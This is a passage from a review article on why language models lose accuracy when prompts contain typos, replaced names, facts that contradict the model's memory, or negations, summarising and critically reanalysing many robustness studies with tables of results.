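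The amount of attention that typos divert is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. When 10% of the words had swapped letters, the misspelled tokens drew 31% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B but only 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, yet both models lost 28 points on GSM8K. Typos also diverted less of Llama's attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but lowered its accuracy far more on GSM8K.

The team ran Llama-3.1-8B on five versions of the same 500 GSM8K problems to separate the effect of fragmentation from that of a longer prompt. One version had enough neutral words added to match the length of the misspelled prompts. Fragmentation in the table is the number of new tokens divided by the length of the clean prompt.

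| Version | Tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0% | 69.4% |
| Filler words | 63 | 1.0% | 68.6% |
| Neutral extra words | 62 | 1.0% | 66.2% |
| Wrong keys | 62 | 8.0% | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 7.9% | 68.2% |

The filler row supports the claim that length alone does little harm. The evidence that fragmentation lowers accuracy is weaker. The model solved only ten fewer problems out of 500 with wrong keys than with neutral words of the same length, a difference that could easily be chance. Swapped letters caused as much fragmentation as wrong keys, yet the model did better with them than with the neutral words. The losses are also strangely small. In the main experiment, the same model at the same typo rate lost 18 points to wrong keys and 28 to swapped letters, compared with 5 and 1 here.

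Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swapped letters don't fit, and rely instead on a regression. They took 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly, and looked for what predicted a wrong answer after the typos. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.93. A 20% chance of failure, for example, would rise to about 33%. When the regression also accounted for the change in length, the multiplier rose to 2.84.

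These cases include typo rates from 5% to 30%. Prompts with more fragmentation usually had more misspelled words too, so almost any measure of the amount of misspelling would have predicted failure. The regression rules out length as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the failures came from the fragments themselves or from the wrong letters in them.

### Restoring attention, content or both

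In the most ambitious experiment, Zhu and colleagues tried to undo each kind of damage separately. While each model worked on 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters, they replaced its attention pattern with the one from the clean prompt, the representations of the misspelled tokens with those of the correct ones, or both. They report the results as percentages of the lost accuracy, which the table converts into numbers of problems.

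| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost to typos | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Change after restoring attention | −14 | −6 | −13 | −23 |
| Change after restoring content | +19 | +6 | −6 | +3 |
| Change after restoring both | +24 | +13 | +10 | −7 |

Restoring attention alone made every model worse. Zhu and colleagues explain that the model then attends to the right place, but the content there is still wrong. In all four models, restoring both attention and content helped more than the sum of the separate effects, so they conclude that the two kinds of damage have to be repaired together.

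With 100 problems per model, only seven of the twelve changes are clearly different from zero. Restoring content alone had a reliable effect only in Llama, where it recovered most of what restoring both recovered. The method also seems to cause some damage. A perfect restoration would recreate the clean run and recover every lost answer, but Qwen got seven more problems wrong after the researchers restored both. Because the clean and misspelled prompts differ in length, the researchers had to match their tokens approximately, and that mismatch may cause some of the harm from restoring attention.

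A simpler experiment supports the view that models need the fragments of a broken word to work out what the word was. When the team reduced the attention that Llama-3.1-8B paid to tokens with unusual representations, accuracy fell further, by up to 31 points on GSM8K, so that attention is at least partly useful.

### Splitting words without misspelling them

If typos lower accuracy mainly by splitting words into more tokens, splitting correctly spelled words should lower it by a similar amount. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), models generally did better on texts in which every word was a single token. But tokenizers mostly split rare words, and texts with rare words may be harder anyway.

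Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Broken Tokens?*, splitting the words of each prompt at random into smaller pieces than usual without changing any letters. This is possible because a tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows several ways to split a word, although the tokenizer always uses the same one. For example, "cat" can also be split into "c" and "at". Over 20 benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. Even when every letter was a separate token, Qwen kept 90.8%.

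On GSM8K, randomly splitting words throughout the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 11.7 points, while misspelling one word in ten lowered it by 18 to 28 points in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment. The two teams used different prompts, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap suggests that fragmentation accounts for only part of the damage from typos.

Zhu and colleagues' comparison of different errors also supports this. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 questions per benchmark, with 10% of the words changed.

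| Change | Fragmentation on GSM8K | GSM8K | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95% | 88% |
| Words that sound alike | 0% | 93% | 91% |
| Wrong keys | 3.5% | 90% | 89% |
| Swapped letters | 4.8% | 79% | 89% |
| Errors typical of scanned text | 6.1% | 91% | 89% |

Scanning errors caused the most fragmentation but barely lowered accuracy. When the team doubled the rate of these errors, fragmentation rose to 15.4% and the model still solved 93% of the problems. The team concludes that fragmentation lowers accuracy only when it produces pieces that are rare in the model's training data.

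One exception appears in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026), where OLMo-2-7B solved coding problems more often from prompts with typos than from correctly spelled prompts with unusual splits. But the unusual splits lengthened the prompts more than the typos did, so they probably broke up more of the text. OLMo also coped worst with unusual splits among the models in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

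The choice of tokenizer affects robustness to typos. In *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep whole words together tended to be more vulnerable, since one wrong letter replaces a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. *KOMBO* (2026) reports the same for Korean, where models that read larger units were far more vulnerable than those that read single characters or parts of characters.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares two small models with the same tokenizer, so typos split words into the same fragments for both. One model had ordinary token representations. The other built them from the characters in each token, so tokens with similar spellings started out with similar representations. On 110 pairs of prompts, typos changed the second model's predictions less. This suggests that fragments do less harm when the model has information about their spelling, although both models have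 only 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### How models rebuild words

Researchers have also looked inside models for the point where the pieces become a word again. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are normally a single token and broke them up, either by splitting them unusually or by adding a typo. At each layer of Llama2-7B, they checked whether the representation at the word's last piece was closer to the original word than to any other token in the vocabulary. At the best layer, this was true of more than 80% of the correctly spelled words but only about 40% of the misspelled ones. It was true in at least one layer for 93% of the correctly spelled words and 66% of the misspelled ones.

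This comparison comes closest to explaining why typos do more harm than splitting alone. A model can often recover a word that has been split, but much less reliably when some of the letters are wrong. But a failed match doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the word, since it may represent the meaning in some other way.

The effect of a typo also depends on where the word is split. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that when "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama2-7B predicts much the same next words as usual, such as "technology". When the split is "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" or "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The second split looks more natural to a person, so human intuition is a poor guide to which typos will cause trouble.

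Busigin and Pinter traced how a model combines the pieces of a word. In the model's second layer, attention carries information about the first piece to the position of the last one. The *feed-forward network*, the part of a layer that processes each position separately after attention, then merges the two. They found the same two stages in twelve models, always in the first 30% of the layers. A model uses attention to collect the pieces of a word, which helps to explain why accuracy fell when Zhu and colleagues suppressed attention to unusual tokens.

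In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need the rebuilt words. They fed in text split into single letters and removed the rebuilt words from the models' internal representations. Accuracy fell substantially when they did this from the early layers on, but hardly at all when they started later. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the early layers also reduced word recovery and accuracy.

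However, a model that recovers more words than another isn't always more robust. On the ARC-Challenge science test, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 71% of the words and lost 34 points, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 55% and lost only 4. Qwen may represent words in a way that this measure misses, or it may not need to recover as many.

### Typo neurons and typo heads

Tsuji and colleagues looked for *neurons*, the individual units inside a model's feed-forward networks, that respond specifically to typos. They compared each neuron's activity on three versions of each definition. One was clean, one had a typo ("young" misspelled as the tokens "you" and "neg"), and one was spelled correctly but split into the same number of tokens as the typo version ("y" and "oung"). The third version let them exclude neurons that respond to any word split into several tokens. They called the 0.5% of neurons with the strongest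 extra response to the misspelled version *typo neurons*.

If these neurons only repair typos, switching them off should lower accuracy on misspelled text but not on clean text. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, switching them off lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. But accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%. In the two larger models, accuracy on both kinds of text fell by 3 to 7 points. The neurons therefore seem to do general word processing that is also needed for typos.

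The evidence for specialised attention heads is weaker. In Gemma 2 27B, switching off the 22 "typo heads" lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 95% to 67%, but switching off 22 random heads lowered it to 33%. The typo heads mattered more than random ones only in the smallest model. These heads spread their attention more widely when a typo was present, which seems to conflict with the idea that fragments capture attention. Both findings can be true, because Zhu and colleagues averaged over all heads, while Tsuji and colleagues picked out the few that changed most.

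Tsuji and colleagues also point out that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair typos from those that typos disrupt. Some of the strongest responses may therefore come from disrupted neurons. In the smallest Gemma model, typo neurons in the middle layers were more common when the model got the answer wrong.

A model can recognise a typo and still answer less accurately because of it. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano began several of its answers to legal questions with "Likely a typo...", although the prompt asked only for the letter of an option. Typos still lowered accuracy for all three models tested. Zheng and colleagues gave correctly spelled text, split into single letters, to models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. These models often understood the request but replied in misspelled English, such as "I aam glade tio hear". They seem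 to have treated the unusual tokens as spelling mistakes and continued in the same style. After training on instructions and responses, the models replied normally.

### Why arithmetic suffers more than reading questions

Zhu and colleagues attribute the heavy losses on GSM8K to damaged information that a model can't recover from the rest of the prompt. A passage in BoolQ often contains several clues to the answer, so the model can still answer when one word is damaged. In a mathematics problem, each quantity usually appears only once.

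They first tested this on 237 cases in which a model had solved the clean problem. When the swapped characters were in a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when they were elsewhere. After accounting for whether the swaps were in a number, neither the share of misspelled tokens nor the amount of diverted attention made a reliable difference. They also tested it on problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Swapping letters in the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21 points, while doing the same to an equal length of irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be chance.

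But swapping digits in a number usually changes the problem itself. If 48 apples become 84 apples, a model that solves the new problem correctly still gets no credit, because its answer is scored against the old one. A person couldn't read past that error either. The edit changes the meaning, but the experiment scores it as a typo. Zhu and colleagues note that an altered number is still a valid number and is too short to fragment, but they treat this as a limit on spelling repair, not as a flaw in the test. Altered numbers may be one reason why swapped letters lower accuracy by 24 points on GSM8K but only 7 on BoolQ. Some of the most damaging errors in the study therefore involve no fragmentation.

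*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* describes a fairer test, because its typo program, MulTypo, skips digits and number words and so leaves the quantities in a problem intact. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models in 12 languages, with typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. With typos in 40% of the words, the average mathematics score for Gemma's instruction-tuned models still fell from about 48% to 33%. At 70%, Qwen's fell from about 40% to 27%. These losses are large, but much smaller than Qwen3.5-9B's fall from 84.5% to 19.1% with typos in only 30% of the words. Intact numbers may be one reason, but the models, languages and typos also differ between the two studies.

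Zhao and colleagues describe inference between sentences as comparatively robust, and Qwen's score on this task hardly changed at a typo rate of 10%. But the task has only three possible answers, so a model that guesses will be right about a third of the time, which limits how far its score can fall. The table shows results for one model, Gemma 3 4B, averaged over four languages.

| | Inference | Reading questions | Mathematics |
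|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in 10% of words | 55.8% | 76.6% | 53.8% |
| Typos in 70% of words | 43.2% | 61.9% | 38.8% |
| Expected from guessing | 33% | 25% | about 0% |
| Share of the lead over guessing that was lost | 56% | 29% | 28% |

The three losses are nearly equal in points, but inference did worst relative to guessing. For this model at least, inference appears robust in good part because it has few answer options.

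The kind of typo strongly affects accuracy on mathematics problems. MulTypo imitates human typing errors by using neighbouring keys and swapping only letters that different hands type. When Zhao and colleagues used random characters, the same model solved only 12.0% of the problems at the 70% typo rate, compared with 38.8% for the human-like typos. They suggest that models' training data contains ordinary typing errors. If the random typos also changed numbers in the problems, that could explain part of the gap. Tests that use random characters may therefore exaggerate how much real typos lower accuracy.

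The effect of typos also depends on the language. With typos in 10% of the words, Gemma's average score rose by 2% of its value in English but fell by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali. Qwen's fell by 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. Showing the models more worked examples in the prompt raised their scores but not their robustness.

### Differences between models

*LANTERN* found no consistent pattern in how typos affect accuracy across models and benchmarks. Kodavali and Singh added typos by doubling or removing letters in up to half of the words in each question. On MMLU, typos lowered the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini by as much as 10.6%, the largest drop of any model. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the small Gemma-2-2B did slightly better with typos than without. On MUSR, the accuracy of Phi-4 fell by up to 9.8%, while that of the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B rose slightly.

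Kodavali and Singh suspect that the Phi models are fragile because they learned largely from synthetic and filtered text, which contains few errors. That would fit the better results on human-like typos, but Kodavali and Singh didn't test this explanation. The small gains by weak models on hard benchmarks could easily be due to chance.

Models also differ more in their response to typos than to missing words. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared how harm grew with the amount of noise in different language models. This pattern varied between models by about 5% for four kinds of character error, but by only 2% for dropped words. The effect of a wrong letter depends on how each model's tokenizer splits the misspelled word, while dropping a word leaves the tokens of the other words intact.

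### Correcting the spelling first

Zhu and colleagues tested several remedies for typos with Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 questions each from BoolQ and GSM8K. Correcting the text with a spell-checker before the model answered had no clear effect. Across the four combinations of benchmark and typo type, the change ranged from 4 fewer right answers to 3 more. Warning the model about the typos led to between 4 and 15 fewer right answers.

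When the model was asked to correct the prompt first, it got 8 more answers right on GSM8K with wrong-key typos and no more with swapped letters. On BoolQ with wrong-key typos, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model rewriting parts of the passage that the question depended on. But a model that had only lost the relevant facts would still get about half of the yes/no questions right by guessing, so many of its outputs were probably not usable answers. When the larger Llama-3.3-70B corrected the prompts instead, accuracy on BoolQ with wrong-key typos rose from 72% to 80%, slightly above the clean score. The other three results didn't change.

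The team also wrote a program that flags rare, unexpected or unusually fragmented words and replaces them with similarly spelled common words. It was good at finding the errors, but it restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time, and it did not reliably improve accuracy for any of the four models on either benchmark. A wrong correction can be worse than the typo, because it gives the model a common word with a different meaning and no sign of an error. The program could not correct altered numbers, since 84 looks as correct as 48.

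## Why can a different name change the answer?

Replacing Lisbon with Oslo leaves nothing for a spell-checker to correct, but it can still change a model's answer. Whether that change is an error depends on what the name does in the text. There are three cases:

- The name has nothing to do with the answer. If Carla becomes Zainabu in a problem about sharing apples, the number of apples stays the same.
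- The name is the answer or decides it. In the hotel example, Oslo becomes the right city, and the answer to "Is it in Portugal?" changes from yes to no.
- The new name contradicts something the model remembers. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, edited a passage about the actor David Soul so that it gives his birthplace as Amritsar instead of Chicago.

A model's *parametric memory* is the set of facts and associations stored in its weights. The third case involves this memory most obviously, but it may also help a model with texts about familiar people and places when those texts say nothing false.

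### Names that shouldn't matter

In MemoReason, Tighidet and colleagues also tested three models with only the names replaced, or only the numbers and dates, to find out which replacements mattered. They used the 400 questions whose answers stay the same. The table gives accuracy on the original passages and the change after each replacement, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

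| Model | Original | Numbers and dates replaced | Names replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 58.3% | −0.6 | −3.8* | −4.6* |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 74.5% | −0.8 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.5% | −4.5* | −1.7 | −4.0* |

The data don't establish that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct depends on familiar names and Qwen3.5-35B on familiar numbers, although the results seem to fit that pattern. The interval for Qwen's result with new names runs from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 0.5, so new names may have lowered Qwen's score as much as OLMo's.

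Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found larger losses in *Stress Testing Generalization*. They used GPT-4o mini to replace nouns in GSM8K mathematics problems, including the names of people and animals. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 79.5%. All seven models tested lost accuracy, from 3.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1-8B to 10.4 for Qwen2.5-72B, so using a larger model did not prevent the loss.

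The team then varied how much the new words differed in meaning from the old ones. With close substitutes, such as "banana" for "apple", Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.0%. It fell to 78.1% with more distant words and to 70.7% with the most distant ones. At the same three levels, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 54.7% to 51.5%, 48.0% and 44.0%. But at the second and third levels the team also told GPT-4o mini to replace verbs, so those figures don't measure the effect of nouns alone. Replacing a noun can also change the correct answer, as when a bicycle becomes a tricycle in a problem about wheels. The team asked for "imaginative" replacements, and even a few that changed the correct answer would account for part of the losses.

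*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests this more carefully, using questions about insincere politeness in the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. For example, a model has to choose what a character really means by congratulating a rival on her pregnancy. The researchers made two sets of new character names and applied each set consistently, without changing the dialogue or the characters' ranks and relationships. Two other models reviewed the renamed questions, and the team dropped 17 that depended on a name or could not be fixed. The table shows accuracy on the remaining 508 questions, with results for the two sets of new names averaged.

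| Model | Original names | New names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.9% | 58.2% | −9.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.5% | 52.7% | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.2% | 32.5% | −3.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8% | 58.3% | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on scenes from the drama | 63.4% | 64.1% | +0.7 |

Qwen3.8-Max lost almost the same amount with each set of names, so its result is probably not due to chance. The losses of about 4 points are less certain because they amount to only about 20 questions. The trained version of Qwen3-8B lost nothing, even though its training scenes had the same characters under their original names.

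### Changed names and changed numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known comparison of changed names with changed numbers, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. When they changed only the names, the models' scores stayed fairly close to those on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered scores more, and changing both lowered them further, leaving most of the 25 models below their original scores. The team suggested that some models had seen the original problems in training, and that models imitate familiar solutions instead of reasoning formally.

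Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models. Fifty versions of one problem are not fifty independent tests, because a hard problem tends to be hard in every version. They therefore gave each problem its own level of difficulty in a statistical model:

log-odds of a right answer = *a* + *b* × version + *c* × number size + *u*

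Here *u* is how easy the particular problem is, and "version" is 0 for the original and 1 for a new version, so *b* measures the effect of changing the problem. "Number size" is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the text. For a problem containing 12 and 350, it is about 1.1 + 2.5 = 3.6.

The new versions had a statistically significant effect on only 8 of the 20 models. The numbers in the new versions also tended to be larger than in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for number size, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Some of the apparent reasoning failures were therefore probably arithmetic errors.

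This analysis weakens the original conclusion more than it weakens the comparison of names with numbers, because it covers only the versions in which both names and numbers had changed and so doesn't test names separately. Each model also answered only 100 original problems, so a real loss of accuracy may not be statistically significant. Still, new numbers may do more harm than new names because the numbers are larger.

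Newer models show the same order. In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) made five versions of each of 248 school mathematics problems in nine languages, using names that native speakers chose as typical of each language. They found that new names alone don't necessarily lower accuracy. The next table gives their English results for a harder test, which also adds an irrelevant sentence to each problem, and for new numbers alone. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

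| Model | Original | New names and irrelevant sentence | New numbers and irrelevant sentence | New numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0% | 96.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 93.3% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8% | 94.6% | 81.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 91.7% | 79.6% | 81.5% |

When the text also contained an irrelevant sentence, new numbers lowered accuracy by 3 to 14 points more than new names did. The gap was smallest for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The losses with new names may come entirely from the irrelevant sentence, because a sentence that the experimenter considers irrelevant can look relevant to a solver.

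*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) shows how much it can matter whether an added clause is truly irrelevant. In the original study, adding irrelevant clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. In the new test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 such clauses, but GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On those 117, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost at most 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

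### Telling the explanations apart

There are at least four explanations for why an irrelevant name might affect an answer, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model uses remembered facts about the person or place | Real names give better results than invented ones, especially when they are famous |
| The model has memorised the test questions | New names do harm in published questions, but not in questions written after the model's training |
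| Unusual names split into more tokens | Harm grows with the number of fragments, and splitting a familiar name does similar harm |
| The model has associations with particular names | Two equally common names give different answers, with the same bias across many texts |

The main MemoReason result supports the first explanation, since all nine models lost accuracy on at least some kinds of question when invented entities replaced real ones. The character test also fits, because Qwen3.8-Max was the most accurate model on the original scenes and lost the most accuracy, as one would expect if it knew the drama well. However, Kang and colleagues didn't measure how well each model knew the drama. The results from their trained model are also a reason not to assume that familiarity with a text makes a model dependent on its names.

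Tighidet and colleagues tested the prediction about fame. They counted how often the names in each of the 100 passages occurred in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training data, then correlated each passage's average count with the accuracy the model lost on it. If frequent names helped more, the correlation should have been positive, but it was −0.10 (95% interval −0.25 to 0.03). Because the passages all deal with famous topics, even the rarer names may have been familiar enough to help. A fairer test would include obscure real people and places.

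Memorisation could explain the results on school mathematics, because GSM8K is public and old. Długosz and colleagues found no other explanation for the losses of Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B. Larger numbers didn't account for those losses, which disappeared when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt.

Sport is a stronger test because every match is new. In *Moneyball with LLMs*, Upadhyay, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) asked models to compile each player's statistics from written commentary on cricket and basketball. They then replaced the players' names with invented but human-sounding ones, such as "Lionel Cristiano". The table shows the percentage of correct entries before and after the change.

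| Model | Cricket, batting | Cricket, bowling | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52 → 58 | 51 → 60 | 62 → 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53 → 43 | 47 → 47 | 47 → 29 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 39 → 38 | 42 → 41 | 30 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34 → 34 | 40 → 38 | 31 → 21 |

GPT-4.1 can't have memorised the basketball games, because they come from the 2025 season and its training data ended in July 2024. Its score still fell by 18 points when the names changed, perhaps because it had been using what it knew about the players. But familiar names don't always help, because Gemini did better on cricket with invented players.

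The cricket matches go back to 2006, so Upadhyay and colleagues could compare old matches with ones from 2025. GPT-4.1's batting accuracy was about 12 points lower on the recent matches, which is consistent with some memorisation, but Gemini's was about 3 points higher. The old and new matches may also differ in difficulty, so this comparison is weaker evidence than renaming the players in the same match.

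In another version of the same study, the researchers labelled the players "player1", "player2" and so on. These labels consist of common tokens, so if rare tokens caused the losses, the labels should have done less harm than the invented names. Instead, they did more harm in 10 of the 12 comparisons. For GPT-4.1 on basketball, the result was 29% with both kinds of name. However, numbered labels are easy to confuse with one another and with the statistics in the text. They can also remove useful information, as they did in Deußer and colleagues' anonymisation study.

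The results in *MGSM-Pro* also suggest that splitting a name or two into several tokens does little harm in mathematics. Names typical of Swahili or Igbo probably have more tokens than common English ones, but changing only the names made little difference. Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its accuracy even when Zheng and colleagues split words throughout the prompt, and a name is only a small part of a problem.

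In MemoReason, however, invented names such as "Tarvien Molquesp" are both unfamiliar and likely to be split into fragments. An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding a version that keeps the real name but splits it into tokens in an unusual way. Accuracy would fall in that version if fragments were the cause, and stay the same if the model only needed to recognise the person. Real but obscure names with the same number of tokens as the famous ones would test familiarity without adding fragments.

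The evidence that a name's associations can change the answer comes mainly from tasks that involve judgement. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' test, only the person's name differed between versions of a sentence, so the names must have caused the gap between the highest and lowest sentiment scores. But that gap grows as an experimenter tries more names, and it overstates the effect of replacing one ordinary name with another. CheckList counts how many predictions change, which is closer to what a user would see.

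Those results don't show whether associations, frequency or tokenisation caused the differences between names. To separate these causes, an experimenter would need to compare groups of names with equal frequency and equal numbers of tokens, and check whether the same names raised or lowered the scores across many sentences. Associations are a better explanation for changes in sentiment than in arithmetic. A model might treat a sentence as more negative because it names an unpopular politician, but there is no obvious reason for that name to change the answer to an arithmetic problem.

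### When the name decides the answer

In the full MemoReason test, models lost more points on questions whose answers had to change. On questions that required arithmetic, comparing dates or other inference, all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points when the answer had to change. When the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, lost 7.8 points when the answer changed and 1.7 when it didn't. The two groups contain different questions, and the edits replaced numbers as well as names, so the extra loss isn't due to names alone.

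The published figures suggest that the models rarely went wrong by recalling the original answer and repeating it. Between 1.0% and 3.2% of each model's wrong answers on these questions matched the original answer. But the method seems to average over all questions and count those with no errors as zero, which would make the percentages too low. One figure for simple look-up questions is 1.0% of 41 errors, which is less than half an error and makes sense only as such an average.

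The published data still limit how common such recall can be. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an average of 2.0% over 300 questions, each with ten fictitious versions, means that at most about 60 of its 325 errors were repeated answers, so more than four fifths must have been something else. One question about invented places required subtracting 1938 from 1949, and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9 instead of 11. Unfamiliar names may have made it harder for the model to find or keep track of the right dates, but we can't tell from the wrong answer which step failed.

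Reasoning in steps didn't remove the disadvantage on fictitious passages. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning, was more accurate than OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 15.0 points on the original reasoning questions and 12.6 points on the fictitious ones, so its gap between the two was slightly larger. GPT-OSS-20B had a gap of 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at its two higher ones, though the differences between settings could be due to chance.

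### When the text contradicts a remembered fact

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of France is Lyon and then asks for the capital. Attention can copy "Lyon" from the prompt, while the associations in the model's weights favour "Paris". Both affect the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible answer. If these were the only two options, a simplified version of the calculation would be

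P(Lyon) = e^*c* / (e^*c* + e^*m*)

where *c* is the support for Lyon from the text and *m* is the support for Paris from memory. With invented values of 1 for *c* and 2 for *m*, the probability of "Lyon" is 27%. If additional text raises *c* to 2, the probability becomes 50%. A stronger memory raises *m* and has the opposite effect.

In earlier experiments, members of the MemoReason team could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use the text or its memory. They also identified neurons that suppress copying from the prompt. Switching these neurons off changed the model's behaviour when the text and its memory disagreed.

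*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) measured how much the text of a prompt can draw a model away from what it remembers. In it, 31 models had to choose between the capital they remembered and a false one stated in the prompt. One version of the prompt contained a short false statement, and the other a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The passage raised the probability of the false capital in every model, by a median of 0.19 and a range of 0.01 to 0.57. Because the passage is both longer and more coherent than the short statement, this comparison alone doesn't show which property matters more.

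A test that changes a name in an isolated sentence may therefore record more answers from memory than a test that uses a consistent document. But changing the name throughout a document doesn't always make the document consistent. When *Faithfulness-QA* automatically replaced "Chicago" with "Amritsar", one passage said that David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentioned a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox. A careful reader would suspect a mistake, and might reasonably answer "Chicago" unless told to rely only on the passage. Ju and colleagues intend their 99,094 edited examples mainly for training models to follow a supplied text, but a model that learned to follow the text too closely would also repeat its errors.

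In MemoReason, the model is instructed to use only the document, so the right answer is clear. To create conflicts, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the entities, leaving familiar names next to invented facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% on the original passages to 91.9% with 80% of the entities replaced, then rose to 92.3% with all of them replaced. The accuracy of five other models also rose by less than one point at that last step. A mixture of real and invented facts may be slightly harder than a wholly fictitious passage, but most of the loss remained when there were no familiar names to cause a conflict.

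## Why do models often answer as if the word "not" were missing?

Associations learned in training can also outweigh a single short word. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) asked BERT to fill in the blanks in "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". Its top prediction was "fly" for both, with a slightly higher probability for "cannot".

The pair inserted negations into almost 43,000 such sentences. After the negation was added, the large version of BERT kept the same first choice for 31% of the common-sense statements and 54% of one large group of facts. A version of ELMo kept it for 89% of another group.

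Negated sentences may be too rare in training text. If few sentences state what birds can't do, the most similar sentences in the training data are about what birds can do. But rarity can't be the whole explanation. A new BERT trained on an artificial corpus with as many negated sentences as plain ones correctly completed 90% of the sentences it had seen but only 20% of new ones, whether plain or negated. After further training on labelling sentences as true or false, it got every new sentence right.

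Classifiers fine-tuned for inference had a different problem, which Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced to how people had written the training data, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Crowdworkers read a text, often a photo caption, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A quick way to write the false one is to add a negation, as in "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". In the dataset SNLI, 58% of the sentences with a negation contradict the caption, compared with 33% expected by chance, according to *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019). In the training data of a similar dataset, MultiNLI, a sentence with a negation word follows from the first text in only 1,521 of 206,175 examples, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across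 Groups* (2020).

A classifier trained on such data can label every sentence with "never" or "nobody" as a contradiction and be right more often than wrong. It reacts to the negation without working out how it changes the sentence's meaning, as RoBERTa apparently does on the Quora questions.

Larger models did no better at first. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave models openings such as "An expectorant isn't a type of" and measured what share of the probability of their top predictions went to words that would make the sentence false, such as "medicine". The share was 8% for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 17% for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The increase may partly reflect greater knowledge, because a model is unlikely to answer "medicine" unless it knows what an expectorant is.

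InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did slightly worse than GPT-3 on these completions, at 20%, but much better on most inference tests. On one test with three possible answers, GPT-3 got 27% right and InstructGPT got 64%. Truong and colleagues add that ChatGPT did well on some of the hardest examples in a small trial, so their findings may not hold for newer models.

### How often current models repeat their answers

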